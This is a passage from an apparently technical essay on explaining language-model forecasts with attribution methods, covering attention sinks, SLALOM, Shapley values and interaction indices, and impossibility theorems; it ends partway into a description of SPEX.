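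Trained models also tend to put a lot of attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In an experiment in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a small model put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position where it had nothing to do. The sink disappeared when the researchers used a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to one.

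A strong sink makes attention closer to additive. Suppose the sink has a value of zero and a weight of 100 before normalisation, while each word has a weight of 1. Then n words contribute the sum of their values divided by 100 + n. Ten copies of a word contribute 9.2 times as much as one copy, close to the 10 times that an additive model would give. Without the sink, ten copies would contribute as much as one.

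OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a similar mechanism. Each attention unit has a learned constant in the denominator of its weights, so it can ignore every token (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, and their total rises with each copy of a word. The proof therefore does not apply to these models, even for sequences without a start token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) adds that the constant has no value vector, so the weight it absorbs contributes nothing to the average.

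### Very long repetitions

Start tokens and sinks help only to a limited extent. As n grows, the start token's share goes to zero and the average approaches v, so the output levels off, whereas a sum would keep growing.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. As a token is repeated more times after a fixed prefix, the model's internal representation of the last copy approaches that of the token alone. Their proof allows for rotary encodings. In Llama-2, they found this convergence in the first attention layer with 500 copies of words such as "cat" and "dog" after a short prefix. In Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral, the size of the vector for a repeated word also approached that of a first token with more repetitions.

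*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) showed that limited numerical precision makes the problem worse. Assuming that the influence of position fades with distance, they proved that one more copy of the last token changes the final representation less and less as the text grows. Eventually the change is too small to register in the low-precision arithmetic that language models often use. When they asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, to add up a long row of ones, it often answered 100 when there were about a hundred or more.

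These results rule out a transformer that adds correctly over texts of every length. A transformer could still be nearly additive for ordinary forecasts, because a news prompt rarely contains hundreds of copies of anything.

### Could a transformer learn to add?

Leemann and colleagues accept that position information could in theory let a transformer distinguish sequences of different lengths. They argue that it could not learn an additive function in practice, because the layers after attention would have to undo the normalisation for every possible sequence. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens give about 30,000 to the power of 1,024 sequences. They cite a bound on how many input-output pairs a network of BERT's size can represent, and it is far smaller than this number.

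This argument is unconvincing because the bound limits how many arbitrary pairs a network can memorise, and a network that has learned a rule does not need to memorise its results. In the construction with the start token, the network has to divide one number by another, and it can use the same division for every sequence. The counting argument does not rule out that training can find this solution, so whether it can is an empirical question.

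Their experiment used a vocabulary of ten words. "Good", "best" and "perfect" had weights of 0.6, 1 and 1.5, "ok", "bad" and "worst" had weights of −0.6, −1 and −1.5, and the other four words had a weight of zero. The researchers generated texts averaging 15 words, added up the weights in each text to get the log odds of a positive label, and drew a positive or negative label accordingly. They then trained ordinary versions of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these labels, with position vectors and between one and twelve layers.

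They then gave the models texts consisting only of the word "perfect". The log odds should have risen by 1.5 with each copy, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant at every depth. Simple networks without attention followed the rule well.

This shows that the transformers had not learned the rule in a form that extends to repeated words. But the test is far from the training data, where only one word in 20 was "perfect", so a five-word text would consist entirely of that word about once in 3.2 million texts.

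The results differ on ordinary texts. The researchers generated 10,000 more texts in the same way and fitted a weighted sum of word counts to each trained model's log odds. The mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the model and its depth. The true log odds have a variance of about 5.6 over such texts. If the models' outputs varied by a similar amount, the weighted sum explained more than 90% of the variation. The transformers may therefore have learned something close to addition for typical texts but not for extreme ones.

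A four-layer BERT and two words provide a clearer counterexample. The table shows BERT's log odds and the predictions of two other models: an additive model fitted to the first four rows, and SLALOM, the alternative Leemann and colleagues propose.

| Text | BERT | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
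| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

Adding a second "perfect" did not change the score, so an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position. The model then predicts the same score for "worst perfect" as for "worst", but BERT's output for "worst perfect" was 0. No additive model can fit all five rows, even with different weights for each position. This BERT had a start token and position vectors, so the example does not depend on the proof's assumptions.

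### Two scores for each token

SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, is a surrogate model that imitates attention. It gives each token a value v, which is the log odds the token would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines its weight when other tokens are present:

F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "good" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1, while "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −2. The exponentials of the importances are 2.72 and 0.14, so "good" gets 95% of the weight and "the" gets 5%. The weighted average of the values gives log odds of about 1.93, whereas an additive model would sum the values to get 2.5. Although "the" has a positive value, adding it to "good" lowers the output from 2 to 1.93 because it takes weight away from a word with a higher value.

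Running the model on each token alone gives that token's value, and running it on a pair gives the relative importance of the two tokens. In the example, the output of 1.93 is 95% of the way from 0.5 to 2, so "good" has 95% of the weight, which corresponds to a difference in importance of 3. Only differences matter, because adding the same number to every token's importance leaves the weights unchanged. This procedure takes 2N − 1 runs for a vocabulary of N tokens.

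Leemann and colleagues found the procedure numerically unstable and instead fit the scores to the model's outputs from thousands of runs. One version, SLALOM-eff, runs the model on random pairs of tokens from the text, which makes each run fast. The other, SLALOM-fidel, runs it on the full text with up to five random tokens deleted.

They also proved that a transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly. In an experiment, they trained transformers on labels generated by a SLALOM and then fitted a new SLALOM to the trained models. The new SLALOM reproduced the original log odds with a mean squared error below 0.0002. This looks much better than the results for the additive rule, but some of the difference may come from these models processing 16 times as many training texts. However, the SLALOM task also had up to 200 words to learn instead of ten.

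SLALOM makes it easy to see why gradients can mislead in a model that averages. If we gradually remove token i, the sensitivity of the output to its presence is

αᵢ(vᵢ − F)

In the example, the sensitivity is about +0.07 for "good" and −0.07 for "the". These sensitivities always sum to zero, because multiplying every token's presence by the same factor leaves a weighted average unchanged. Gradient times input, applied to token presence, would therefore give scores that sum to zero however strong the forecast is.

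The paper also ranks tokens by a "linearised" score, v × exp(s), which it wrongly describes as proportional to this gradient. The score omits the term αᵢF, which differs between tokens. In the example, the scores are 5.4 for "good" and +0.07 for "the", so the score for "the" has the wrong sign as a measure of the effect of removing it. The score is still a reasonable measure of how strongly a word pulls the average towards one outcome.

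### How well SLALOM predicts

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from reviews and used each method's scores to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME, KernelSHAP and LRP had similar errors, which the researchers suggest may be close to the lowest an additive explanation can achieve.

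The comparison somewhat favours SLALOM-fidel, because it was fitted to small random deletions like those in the test. A linear surrogate fitted to the same deletions would be a fairer baseline, and would show how much of the improvement comes from modelling attention and how much from the similarity between the fitting and test data.

SLALOM had no such lead in tests of how well the scores rank tokens. The table shows results for insertion, where lower is better, and deletion, where higher is better, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The SLALOM figures use the linearised scores.

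| Test | SLALOM-fidel | SLALOM-eff | KernelSHAP | LRP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, insertion | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| Film reviews, deletion | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| Restaurant reviews, insertion | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.053 |
| Restaurant reviews, deletion | 0.687 | 0.801 | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.663 |

KernelSHAP was best or tied for best in all four rows, but with 5,000 samples it took 11.6 seconds per text, against 3.8 for SLALOM-fidel and 2.0 for SLALOM-eff. An analyst who only wants to know which words matter most has little reason to replace Shapley values, except to save time. The case for SLALOM is stronger when the sizes of the effects matter.

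The ranking tests also cannot show whether SLALOM works because it imitates attention. On a simple network without attention, SLALOM-eff beat LIME and KernelSHAP in the insertion and deletion tests.

A more basic limit for forecasting is that SLALOM's output is a weighted average of token values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values of the tokens present. The forecaster described earlier reads a conditional promise to raise interest rates (article A) and a report that the condition holds (article B). Its log odds are −1 with A alone, −0.5 with B alone and +2 with both. If we treat each article as one token, SLALOM's prediction for the pair must lie between −1 and −0.5. Adding the prompt template as a third token does not help. A alone leaves the forecast at its baseline of −1, and under SLALOM this means that adding A cannot raise the forecast when B is present. SLALOM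 captures competition between tokens for attention, but explaining the effect of a conditional promise requires a method that scores combinations of inputs.

### Where a sum is close enough

An additive explanation can be accurate even for a model that averages, as long as the removed text carries little of the total weight. Suppose a model averages 100 equally weighted tokens, two with a value of 2 and the rest with a value of 0. Removing both non-zero tokens lowers the output by 0.04, while the effects of removing each one separately add up to 0.0396, an error of 1%. With only four tokens, two of them still non-zero, removing both lowers the output by 1, but the separate effects add up to 0.67, an error of a third. A sum may therefore work well for removing a few words from a long article but badly for removing whole articles from a short prompt.

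No one seems to have directly repeated the synthetic experiment on a current large language model. Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM to the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOM and to two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For BLOOM, they tested plausibility by checking whether the scores matched the words people had marked as important. For the GPT-4 models, they only showed sample explanations. The convergence that Yona and colleagues found is the closest evidence from newer models, but it concerns long repetitions.

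A study of decisions provides some evidence in the other direction. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two options, such as two drugs. The prompt rated each option low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. They tested each model with and without extended reasoning, and fitted an additive model to its choices:

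log odds of choosing option A = β₀ + Σ βⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the advantage of option A on attribute j, from −2 to +2. For each of three subjects, the researchers fitted the weights on 400 problems and tested them on 100 others.

The additive model predicted 80.4% of the held-out choices. A model that gave every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2%, so the fitted weights captured real differences in how the language models treated the attributes. Some of the remaining errors come from the language models' inconsistency rather than from interactions. When Freedman and Toni posed each problem in four arrangements and sampled three answers to each, two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. At that rate, even a predictor that always chose the most common answer to each problem would be right at most about 86% of the time.

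They also fitted a model that allows interactions by estimating a separate probability for each combination of differences. It predicted 80.6%, almost the same as the additive model. This is only a weak test for interactions, because the 232 possible trade-offs between two options (counting a pair and its mirror image once) had fewer than two training problems each on average. The method also pulls its estimates towards those of an additive model when data are scarce. The test would probably have detected large and widespread interactions, but it could have missed small or rare ones.

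A second task used six attributes of plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. The additive model predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, both without extended reasoning.

The fitted weights were also better than the models' own accounts at identifying which attributes mattered. In 314 cases, the attribute a model named as most important differed from the one with the largest additive contribution. Deleting the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

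These results show that additive scores can be useful for current language models, but the task is unusually favourable to them. Every prompt has the same form, each attribute appears exactly once for each option, and only the ratings change, so the main test never includes the repeated or missing text that the proof relies on. Predicting a choice also requires only the correct sign of the log odds, so a surrogate could still score well if it got their size badly wrong. In contrast, a news forecasting model receives varying numbers of articles, some of which repeat or qualify one another, and its users care about the size of the probability.

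An analyst can check how close a forecaster is to additive by fitting a sum to its outputs on some combinations of articles and measuring the error on others. Two articles give only four possible prompts, so the analyst can instead fit the sum to all four and measure the error that remains. For the forecaster that reads the conditional promise, the best additive fit is off by about 0.6 in log odds on each of the four forecasts. At the baseline, the fit gives a probability of 16%, while the forecaster gives 27%.

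## What goes wrong when inputs duplicate or depend on one another?

The invented forecaster has only four articles, so we can check their scores exhaustively. Articles A and B repeat one statement that raises the log odds by 1.2, while C and D raise them by 0.8, but only together. There are 15 ways to remove one or more articles. For each, we can add up the removed articles' scores to predict how far the forecast will fall, then compare that with the actual fall.

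| Scores for A, B, C and D | Exact predictions | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 8 of 15 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values: 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 3 of 15 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Each article alone: 1.2, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0 of 15 | 0.64 | 1.2 |

Leave-one-out scores are exact as long as at least one article of each pair stays in the prompt. When both articles of a pair are removed, the scores predict too small a fall for A and B (0 instead of 1.2) and too large a fall for C and D (1.6 instead of 0.8). Shapley values are exact only when articles are removed in whole pairs. They predict a fall of 0.6 when A alone is removed, although removing it changes nothing. Shapley values are wrong more often than leave-one-out scores, but their errors are smaller.

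Choosing other weights does not help much. The best additive fit to all 16 possible prompts has the same weights as the Shapley values, and it reproduces two thirds of the variance in the forecasts (0.26 of 0.39). It misses the forecast by 0.5 on eight prompts and by 0.1 on the other eight. With A as the only article, for example, the forecaster gives a probability of 55% and the fit gives 43%.

The two-thirds share does not depend on the sizes 1.2 and 0.8. It is the same for any two articles that duplicate each other or that work only together. For k such articles the share is k/(2ᵏ − 1), which is 43% for three articles, 16% for five and 1% for ten. With ten reprints of one story, the fit's typical error is small despite the 1% share, because a random half of the articles nearly always includes a copy and so the forecast hardly varies. But the fit misses by almost the full effect on the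 one prompt with no copy, which is the only prompt that shows the story's effect.

### Redundancy, synergy and saturation

Two inputs are redundant if either is enough on its own and adding the other changes nothing. This is common in news, where many outlets reprint the same agency story and one inflation figure may appear in a headline, a summary and a table. An article can also duplicate something outside the set of articles, such as the question's background section or a fact the model learned in training. Removing the article then leaves the forecast unchanged, and comparing that article with the others would not explain why.

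C and D show synergy, an effect that inputs have only in combination. One example is a conditional promise and the news that its condition holds. Another is an inflation figure and the figure economists expected, since 3.4% is a surprise only relative to an expectation. A report and its later correction also interact, because the correction lowers the forecast only if the report had raised it.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a similar distinction to divide credit among language models that work as a team. Some results have alternative supports, any one of which is enough, and others have joint supports, whose parts are all necessary. If each variable is 1 when its input is present and 0 when it is absent, "A or B" becomes a + b − ab, and "C and D" becomes cd. Shapley values split the coefficient of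 each product equally among its variables. In the four-article example, A gets 1.2 from its own term and loses 0.6 from its half of −1.2ab, which leaves 0.6. C has no term of its own, so it gets only its half of 0.8cd, which is 0.4.

The interaction is therefore negative for the redundant pair and positive for the synergistic pair, but all four Shapley values are positive. If C and D were reprints of a single story worth 0.8, each would still have a Shapley value of 0.4. A reader who sees only these values cannot tell whether removing one of the two articles would change the forecast or whether both would have to be removed.

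Saturation occurs when the output can barely change any further, as when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the baseline log odds are −1 and five articles each contain independent evidence that adds 1.5 to the log odds. Together they raise the probability from 27% to 99.8%. Removing any one of them lowers it by only about half a percentage point, so the five leave-one-out scores add up to 2.6 points out of a change of 73. Each article alone would raise the probability by 35 points.

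In log odds, each of these removals lowers the forecast by the full 1.5. Changing the scale can therefore distinguish saturation from redundancy, since exact reprints score zero on both scales. This method fails if the model outputs its probability as text, because it may output 99% with either four or five articles. It also fails if some quantity inside the network has levelled off before the output.

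### Adding redundant text to real prompts

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured how redundant inputs affect attribution scores for a real language model. They gave GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Each prompt consisted of units such as instructions, passages and the question. They duplicated units, paraphrased them or added overlapping passages, and scored only the cases where the model's output stayed the same.

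The study compared attention weights, leave-one-out scores and its own method, RISE. RISE credits each unit for the information it provides about the output beyond what all the other units provide, then rescales the credits to sum to one. The table shows results for 30 prompts with overlapping passages. The split index measures how far a method spreads credit over the overlapping text. The removal gap is the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the two highest-ranked units, minus the drop after removing the two lowest-ranked.

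| Method | Split index | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.84 | −3.15 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.01 | 3.79 |
| RISE | 0.01 | 3.79 |

Attention spread credit over the overlapping passages, and the units it ranked highest mattered less on average than those it ranked lowest. The other two methods hardly split credit. However, a low split index does not show that one passage got the credit the copies would have shared, because the copies may all get none. Sengupta and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, two exact duplicates both get zero from RISE, just as A and B both get zero from leave-one-out. This conflicts with their paper's opening example, in which one person gives directions to a café and another repeats them. The first person is supposed to get the credit, but the definition treats the two alike.

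The experiment gives only rough evidence of effect sizes, since the removal gaps have standard deviations of 5 to 7 across prompts. The results for RISE and leave-one-out match to the last digit, including their standard deviations, so this version of RISE was probably equivalent to leave-one-out. In a separate test with 20 examples, a different index of splitting was 0.29 for attention, 0.50 for RISE and 0.73 for leave-one-out, which contradicts the paper's statement that RISE suppresses duplicates best. But an appendix gives RISE values between 0.06 and 0.10 on that index.

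Attribution scores can change because the model's dependence on its inputs has changed, even when its output stays the same. Suppose a prompt contains A, and adding B leaves the forecast unchanged. Removing A lowered the forecast by 1.2 before B was added, but has no effect afterwards, so A's leave-one-out score correctly falls from 1.2 to 0. The researchers are therefore wrong to interpret any change in scores as instability of the explanation just because the output has not changed.

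In one of their prompts, leave-one-out gave 92% of the credit to the question and 8% to one passage, because the model cannot answer a question that is missing. In a forecasting prompt, it therefore makes sense to keep the question and instructions fixed and score only the articles.

### How much error is unavoidable?

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values make different errors on C and D, but neither set can be improved in total. Let x and y be any scores for C and D. Removing C, removing D and removing both each lower the log odds by 0.8, so the three prediction errors are the sizes of

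0.8 − x, 0.8 − y and 0.8 − x − y

Adding the first two expressions and subtracting the last cancels x and y and leaves 0.8, so the three errors must total at least 0.8 whatever the scores are. Leave-one-out puts all of this error on the joint removal, while Shapley values put half on each single removal.

The argument extends to more inputs through linear programming, as You, Qu and colleagues showed in *Sum-of-Parts* (2025). For a set S of inputs, they define

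deletion error = |F(all) − F(all except S) − sum of the scores in S|

insertion error = |F(S only) − F(none) − sum of the scores in S|

and add up each error over every possible S. To get a lower bound on the total, one multiplies each prediction error by a number between −1 and 1, choosing the numbers so that the scores cancel out. In the example above, the multipliers are 1, 1 and −1.

One theorem of this kind bounds the deletion error when the output is 1 if all d inputs are present and 0 otherwise. A second bounds the insertion error when the output is the sum of two such products that share a third of the inputs. Neither theorem by itself shows that the error is large, because multipliers of zero also satisfy the conditions and give a bound of zero. The researchers found the actual sizes with a numerical solver for 2 to 20 inputs. They conjecture that both totals grow exponentially with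 the number of inputs.

A short calculation confirms that the total deletion error grows exponentially. All inputs play the same role, so equal scores can achieve the smallest possible total. For an even number of inputs d, that total is C(d, d/2) − 1, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of them. This gives 1 for two inputs, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty. The number of possible removals grows even faster, so the average error per removal falls from about 0.25 for ten inputs to about 0.18 for twenty. The exponential growth therefore does not mean that predictions for typical removals get worse.

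Insertion tests can be very easy to pass, even for an explanation that credits no input. When the output requires all inputs, scoring every input zero gives a total insertion error of only 1, as You et al. prove, because inserting any smaller set has no effect. Even for the sum of two products, zero scores leave a total error of just 128 over the 262,144 possible insertions of 18 inputs. With reprints, by contrast, deletion is easy to predict and insertion is hard.

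These bounds apply to any list of scores for a fixed input. The paper describes its inputs as correlated, but its theorems are only about outputs that multiply inputs together, and involve no data or statistical correlation. The bounds limit how well scores predict the effect of removing inputs, not how accurate a forecaster can be. The paper also proves that scores for suitable groups of inputs can bring both errors to zero.

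### Scores and the effect of a small change

An analyst may want to know how a forecast would change if a number in the text were different, rather than missing. Suppose two forecasters read only an inflation figure of 3.4%, and both give log odds of −1 without the figure and +0.5 with it. Around 3.4%, one forecaster's log odds rise with inflation, while the other's fall because it treats high inflation as a sign of a coming recession. A complete method must give the figure a score of 1.5 in both cases, so the score cannot show whether 3.5% would have raised or lowered the forecast.

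*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own term. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns using the scores to decide between two possible behaviours of the model in a range near the actual input, such as rising and falling. Its two main assumptions are that the baseline gives some weight to values outside that range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores can guarantee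 better results than guessing. If a rule correctly identifies every rising model, for example, there is a falling model that it always misclassifies.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the actual input fixed and changes the function elsewhere. This changes the output at the baseline, so, by completeness, the score must change too. With the right choice of function, a model whose output rises near the input can have the same score as one whose output falls there.

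This is a worst-case result, and a forecaster trained on real data may not resemble the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a normally distributed a and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the model's response at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained small networks on five tables of data and three image collections, but no text, and tested whether scores could identify the direction of a response or which inputs the output was sensitive to. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

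The models in the theorem's proof depend on a single input and are therefore additive, so the problem comes from the distance between the baseline and the change of interest, not from interactions. If an article can only be present or absent and the baseline is its absence, a complete and linear score for an additive forecaster equals the effect of removing the article. The formal proof assumes continuous inputs, though the researchers expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. For whole articles, the scores become misleading only when articles interact, as when article A scores 0.6 but removing it has no effect.

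Sparse autoencoder activations are continuous, so the theorem is more relevant to them. The theorem would apply to integrated gradients for those features, but not to gradient times input, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The gradient can still fail for larger changes, such as setting a strongly active feature to zero.

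### Rankings that differ between equally good models

Correlated inputs cause a different problem when the explanation is supposed to hold for more than one model. Suppose news about inflation and news about monetary policy usually appear together. Two training runs might produce equally accurate forecasters, one of which relies more on inflation and the other on monetary policy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of the inputs can then have all of these properties:

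- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one input above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model.
- It is complete, meaning that it decides the order of every pair. This has nothing to do with whether scores sum to the change in output.

The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put either inflation or monetary policy first. If it puts inflation first, stability requires the same order for both forecasters, but that order is unfaithful to the forecaster that relies more on monetary policy. Putting monetary policy first fails in the same way. The researchers checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

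The theorem assumes that models with opposite rankings exist, so its practical importance depends largely on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues show that such models must exist if two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the class of models does not favour either one. Swapping the two inputs inside any model that scores them differently gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Real topics are rarely interchangeable, so Caraker and colleagues also measured how often rankings change in practice.

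Researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models, which combine many small decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order of importance in more than 10% of the models. Datasets with more inputs meet this criterion more easily because one pair is enough. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random.

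The evidence for transformers is much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent word pairs, but with only five runs, a single disagreeing run puts a pair over the 10% threshold. Attention is also not an attribution score, and the researchers describe the result as suggestive, not as an extension of the theorem.

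The proposed remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and report a tie where the order remains unclear. This would rarely be practical for a large language model, and the average describes a type of model instead of the one in use. The theorem does not apply to explanations of a single fixed forecaster, whose inputs can all be ranked faithfully unless some scores are equal. It is relevant when someone concludes from one forecaster that inflation news matters more than monetary policy news to language models in general, or assumes that last year's ranking still holds after an update.

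The paper's summary of related work wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, and the theorem limits what one can infer from scores that have them.

### When one input causes another

Inputs are often correlated because one causes the other. Suppose a model's forecast depends only on an inflation figure and rises by 1 for each unit of inflation. For each unit above the baseline, integrated gradients give the inflation figure a score of 1 and the oil price a score of 0, even if oil prices account for 0.7 of that unit. These scores describe the model accurately, but someone who wants to trace the forecast back to events in the world may prefer to give oil some credit.

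*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. The analyst supplies a graph of which inputs cause which, and a separate model predicts each input from its causes. The method then divides each input's change into a part that its causes explain and a remainder. In the example, oil gets 0.7 and inflation gets 0.3. The scores still sum to the change in the forecast. In tests on simulated data and gene activity, the method identified upstream causes better than ordinary integrated gradients did.

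For news, such a graph might record that B copied its report from A. The method could then transfer credit from B to A, but only because the analyst supplied that fact, which is not in the forecaster. The method can also give a large score to an input that the forecaster never uses, as it does with oil here, so it is unsuitable for an audit. A wrong graph would produce wrong scores even if the analyst had perfect access to the model.

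### Working with one fixed forecaster

The simplest response to these results is to run the model on the change of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This can take many runs when inputs are continuous. In their example with ten inputs, it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect over 90% of the models whose output can move by more than 1% when inputs change by 5%, even if the output cannot change faster than the inputs. Testing the removal of whole articles takes far fewer runs. An analyst who wants to know what the forecast would be without articles A and B needs only one more prompt, run repeatedly if the model samples its answers.

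Another response is to limit the question to one that can be answered with a list of scores. Leave-one-out scores exactly describe the effect of removing a single input, and gradients describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. An analyst who knows that A and B are reprints can also treat them as one input. If C and D are treated as a second input, the example becomes additive, and the pairs' scores of 1.2 and 0.8 predict the effect of removing either pair or both.

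A method that gives up completeness or linearity avoids the theorem about small changes, but its scores may still not be useful. Leave-one-out is not complete, yet it also gives both inflation forecasters a score of 1.5, which does not show their direction near 3.4%. Causal integrated gradients are complete but not linear in the sense of the theorem, because they give oil credit even though its own term in the model is zero. They therefore answer a different question from the original one.

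With one forecaster and one prompt, an analyst can still measure the effect of any particular removal. The analyst can also look for interactions with relatively few prompts, for example by comparing each article's leave-one-out score with its effect when it is the only article included. For A these are 0 and 1.2, a sign of redundancy, and for C they are 0.8 and 0, a sign of synergy. Equal scores do not prove that an article acts independently, because it may duplicate one source and complete another. The comparison also does not identify the other article involved. For twenty articles it takes 42 prompts, and removing every pair takes another 190, while testing all combinations would take over a million. Removing pairs would still miss a story that three outlets had reprinted, because one copy would always remain.

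## Which explanations can represent interactions, and what do they cost?

An explanation can show redundancy and synergy if it scores combinations of articles as well as single ones. For the four-article forecaster, a constant and four effects reproduce all 16 forecasts exactly. However, the number of possible combinations doubles with every added input, so practical methods have to avoid measuring them all.

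### One term for every combination

Any output that depends on which inputs are present equals a sum with one term for each combination of inputs:

F(S) = Σ e(T), over every subset T of S

F(S) is the forecast when the prompt contains only the articles in S. The term e(T) is what the combination T adds beyond the terms of its smaller parts, and the term for the empty set is the baseline. The literature calls these terms Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi dividends. An analyst can compute them from the smallest combination upwards:

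e(A) = F(A) − F(none) = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2

e(AB) = F(AB) − F(A) − F(B) + F(none) = 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 1 = −1.2

B also gets 1.2, and the −1.2 for A and B together keeps the governor's statement from being counted twice. C and D together get 0.8, the constant is −1, and the other 11 terms, including those for C alone and D alone, are zero. The table shows the sum of the terms for every possible prompt.

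| Articles present | C and D not both present | C and D both present |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | −1 (3 prompts) | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 (1 prompt) |
| A or B, not both | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 (6 prompts) | −1 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1 (2 prompts) |
| A and B | −1 + 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.2 (3 prompts) | −1 + 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 1 (1 prompt) |

An analyst who did not know the forecaster's formula could recover it this way from 16 runs. The exact calculation is practical when there are few inputs. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), for example, covers all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model agent. But a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, which is too many terms to measure or read. Larger problems are manageable only if the expansion is sparse, with nearly all of its terms close to zero.

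### Shapley interaction values

Shapley interaction values extend the averaging behind Shapley values to combinations. For articles i and j, the quantity to average is

F(S, i and j) − F(S and i) − F(S and j) + F(S)

This is the joint effect of the two articles minus the sum of their separate effects, when the articles in S are already in the prompt. The average gives every possible size of S the same total weight. In the example, the result is −1.2 for A and B, 0.8 for C and D, and 0 for every other pair. The negative value again indicates that A and B are redundant, and the positive value indicates that C and D are synergistic.

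Adding these pair values to the ordinary Shapley values does not give a complete explanation, because the Shapley values already sum to 2 and the pair values change the total to 1.6. A variant, the Shapley-Taylor index, keeps the total at 2. When limited to pairs, it assigns 1.2 each to A and B, 0 each to C and D, −1.2 to the first pair and 0.8 to the second.

An index that stops at pairs has to assign the effects of larger combinations to pairs or single inputs. If three articles add 0.9 to the log odds, but only when all three are present, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 0.3, and the Shapley interaction value gives each pair 0.45. A reader would see three pair effects, although no pair has any effect without the third article.

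Exact values again require a run for every combination of inputs, and sampling becomes harder as interactions involve more inputs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) bounds the variance of one common estimator. For interactions among k of n inputs, with k at least 2, the bound scales as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 20 articles, triples therefore need about 20 times as many runs as pairs for the same bound.

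### Finding the large terms with SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the few large terms without listing every candidate. They use a different expansion, the Fourier transform for inputs that are present or absent:

F(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of inputs in both S and T) × f(T), over every combination T

Each Fourier term is added when an even number of its inputs are present and subtracted when the number is odd. In the example, the constant is 0.1, and the coefficients are −0.3 for A, B and the pair AB, −0.2 for C and D, and +0.2 for CD. The example therefore has six Fourier effects, compared with four subset terms, but the Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise. A subset term for five inputs adds and subtracts 32 forecasts, so independent noise of 0.1 in each forecast becomes noise of 0.57 in the term. A Fourier coefficient is an average over forecasts, so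 much of the noise cancels.

SPEX finds the coefficients in three steps:

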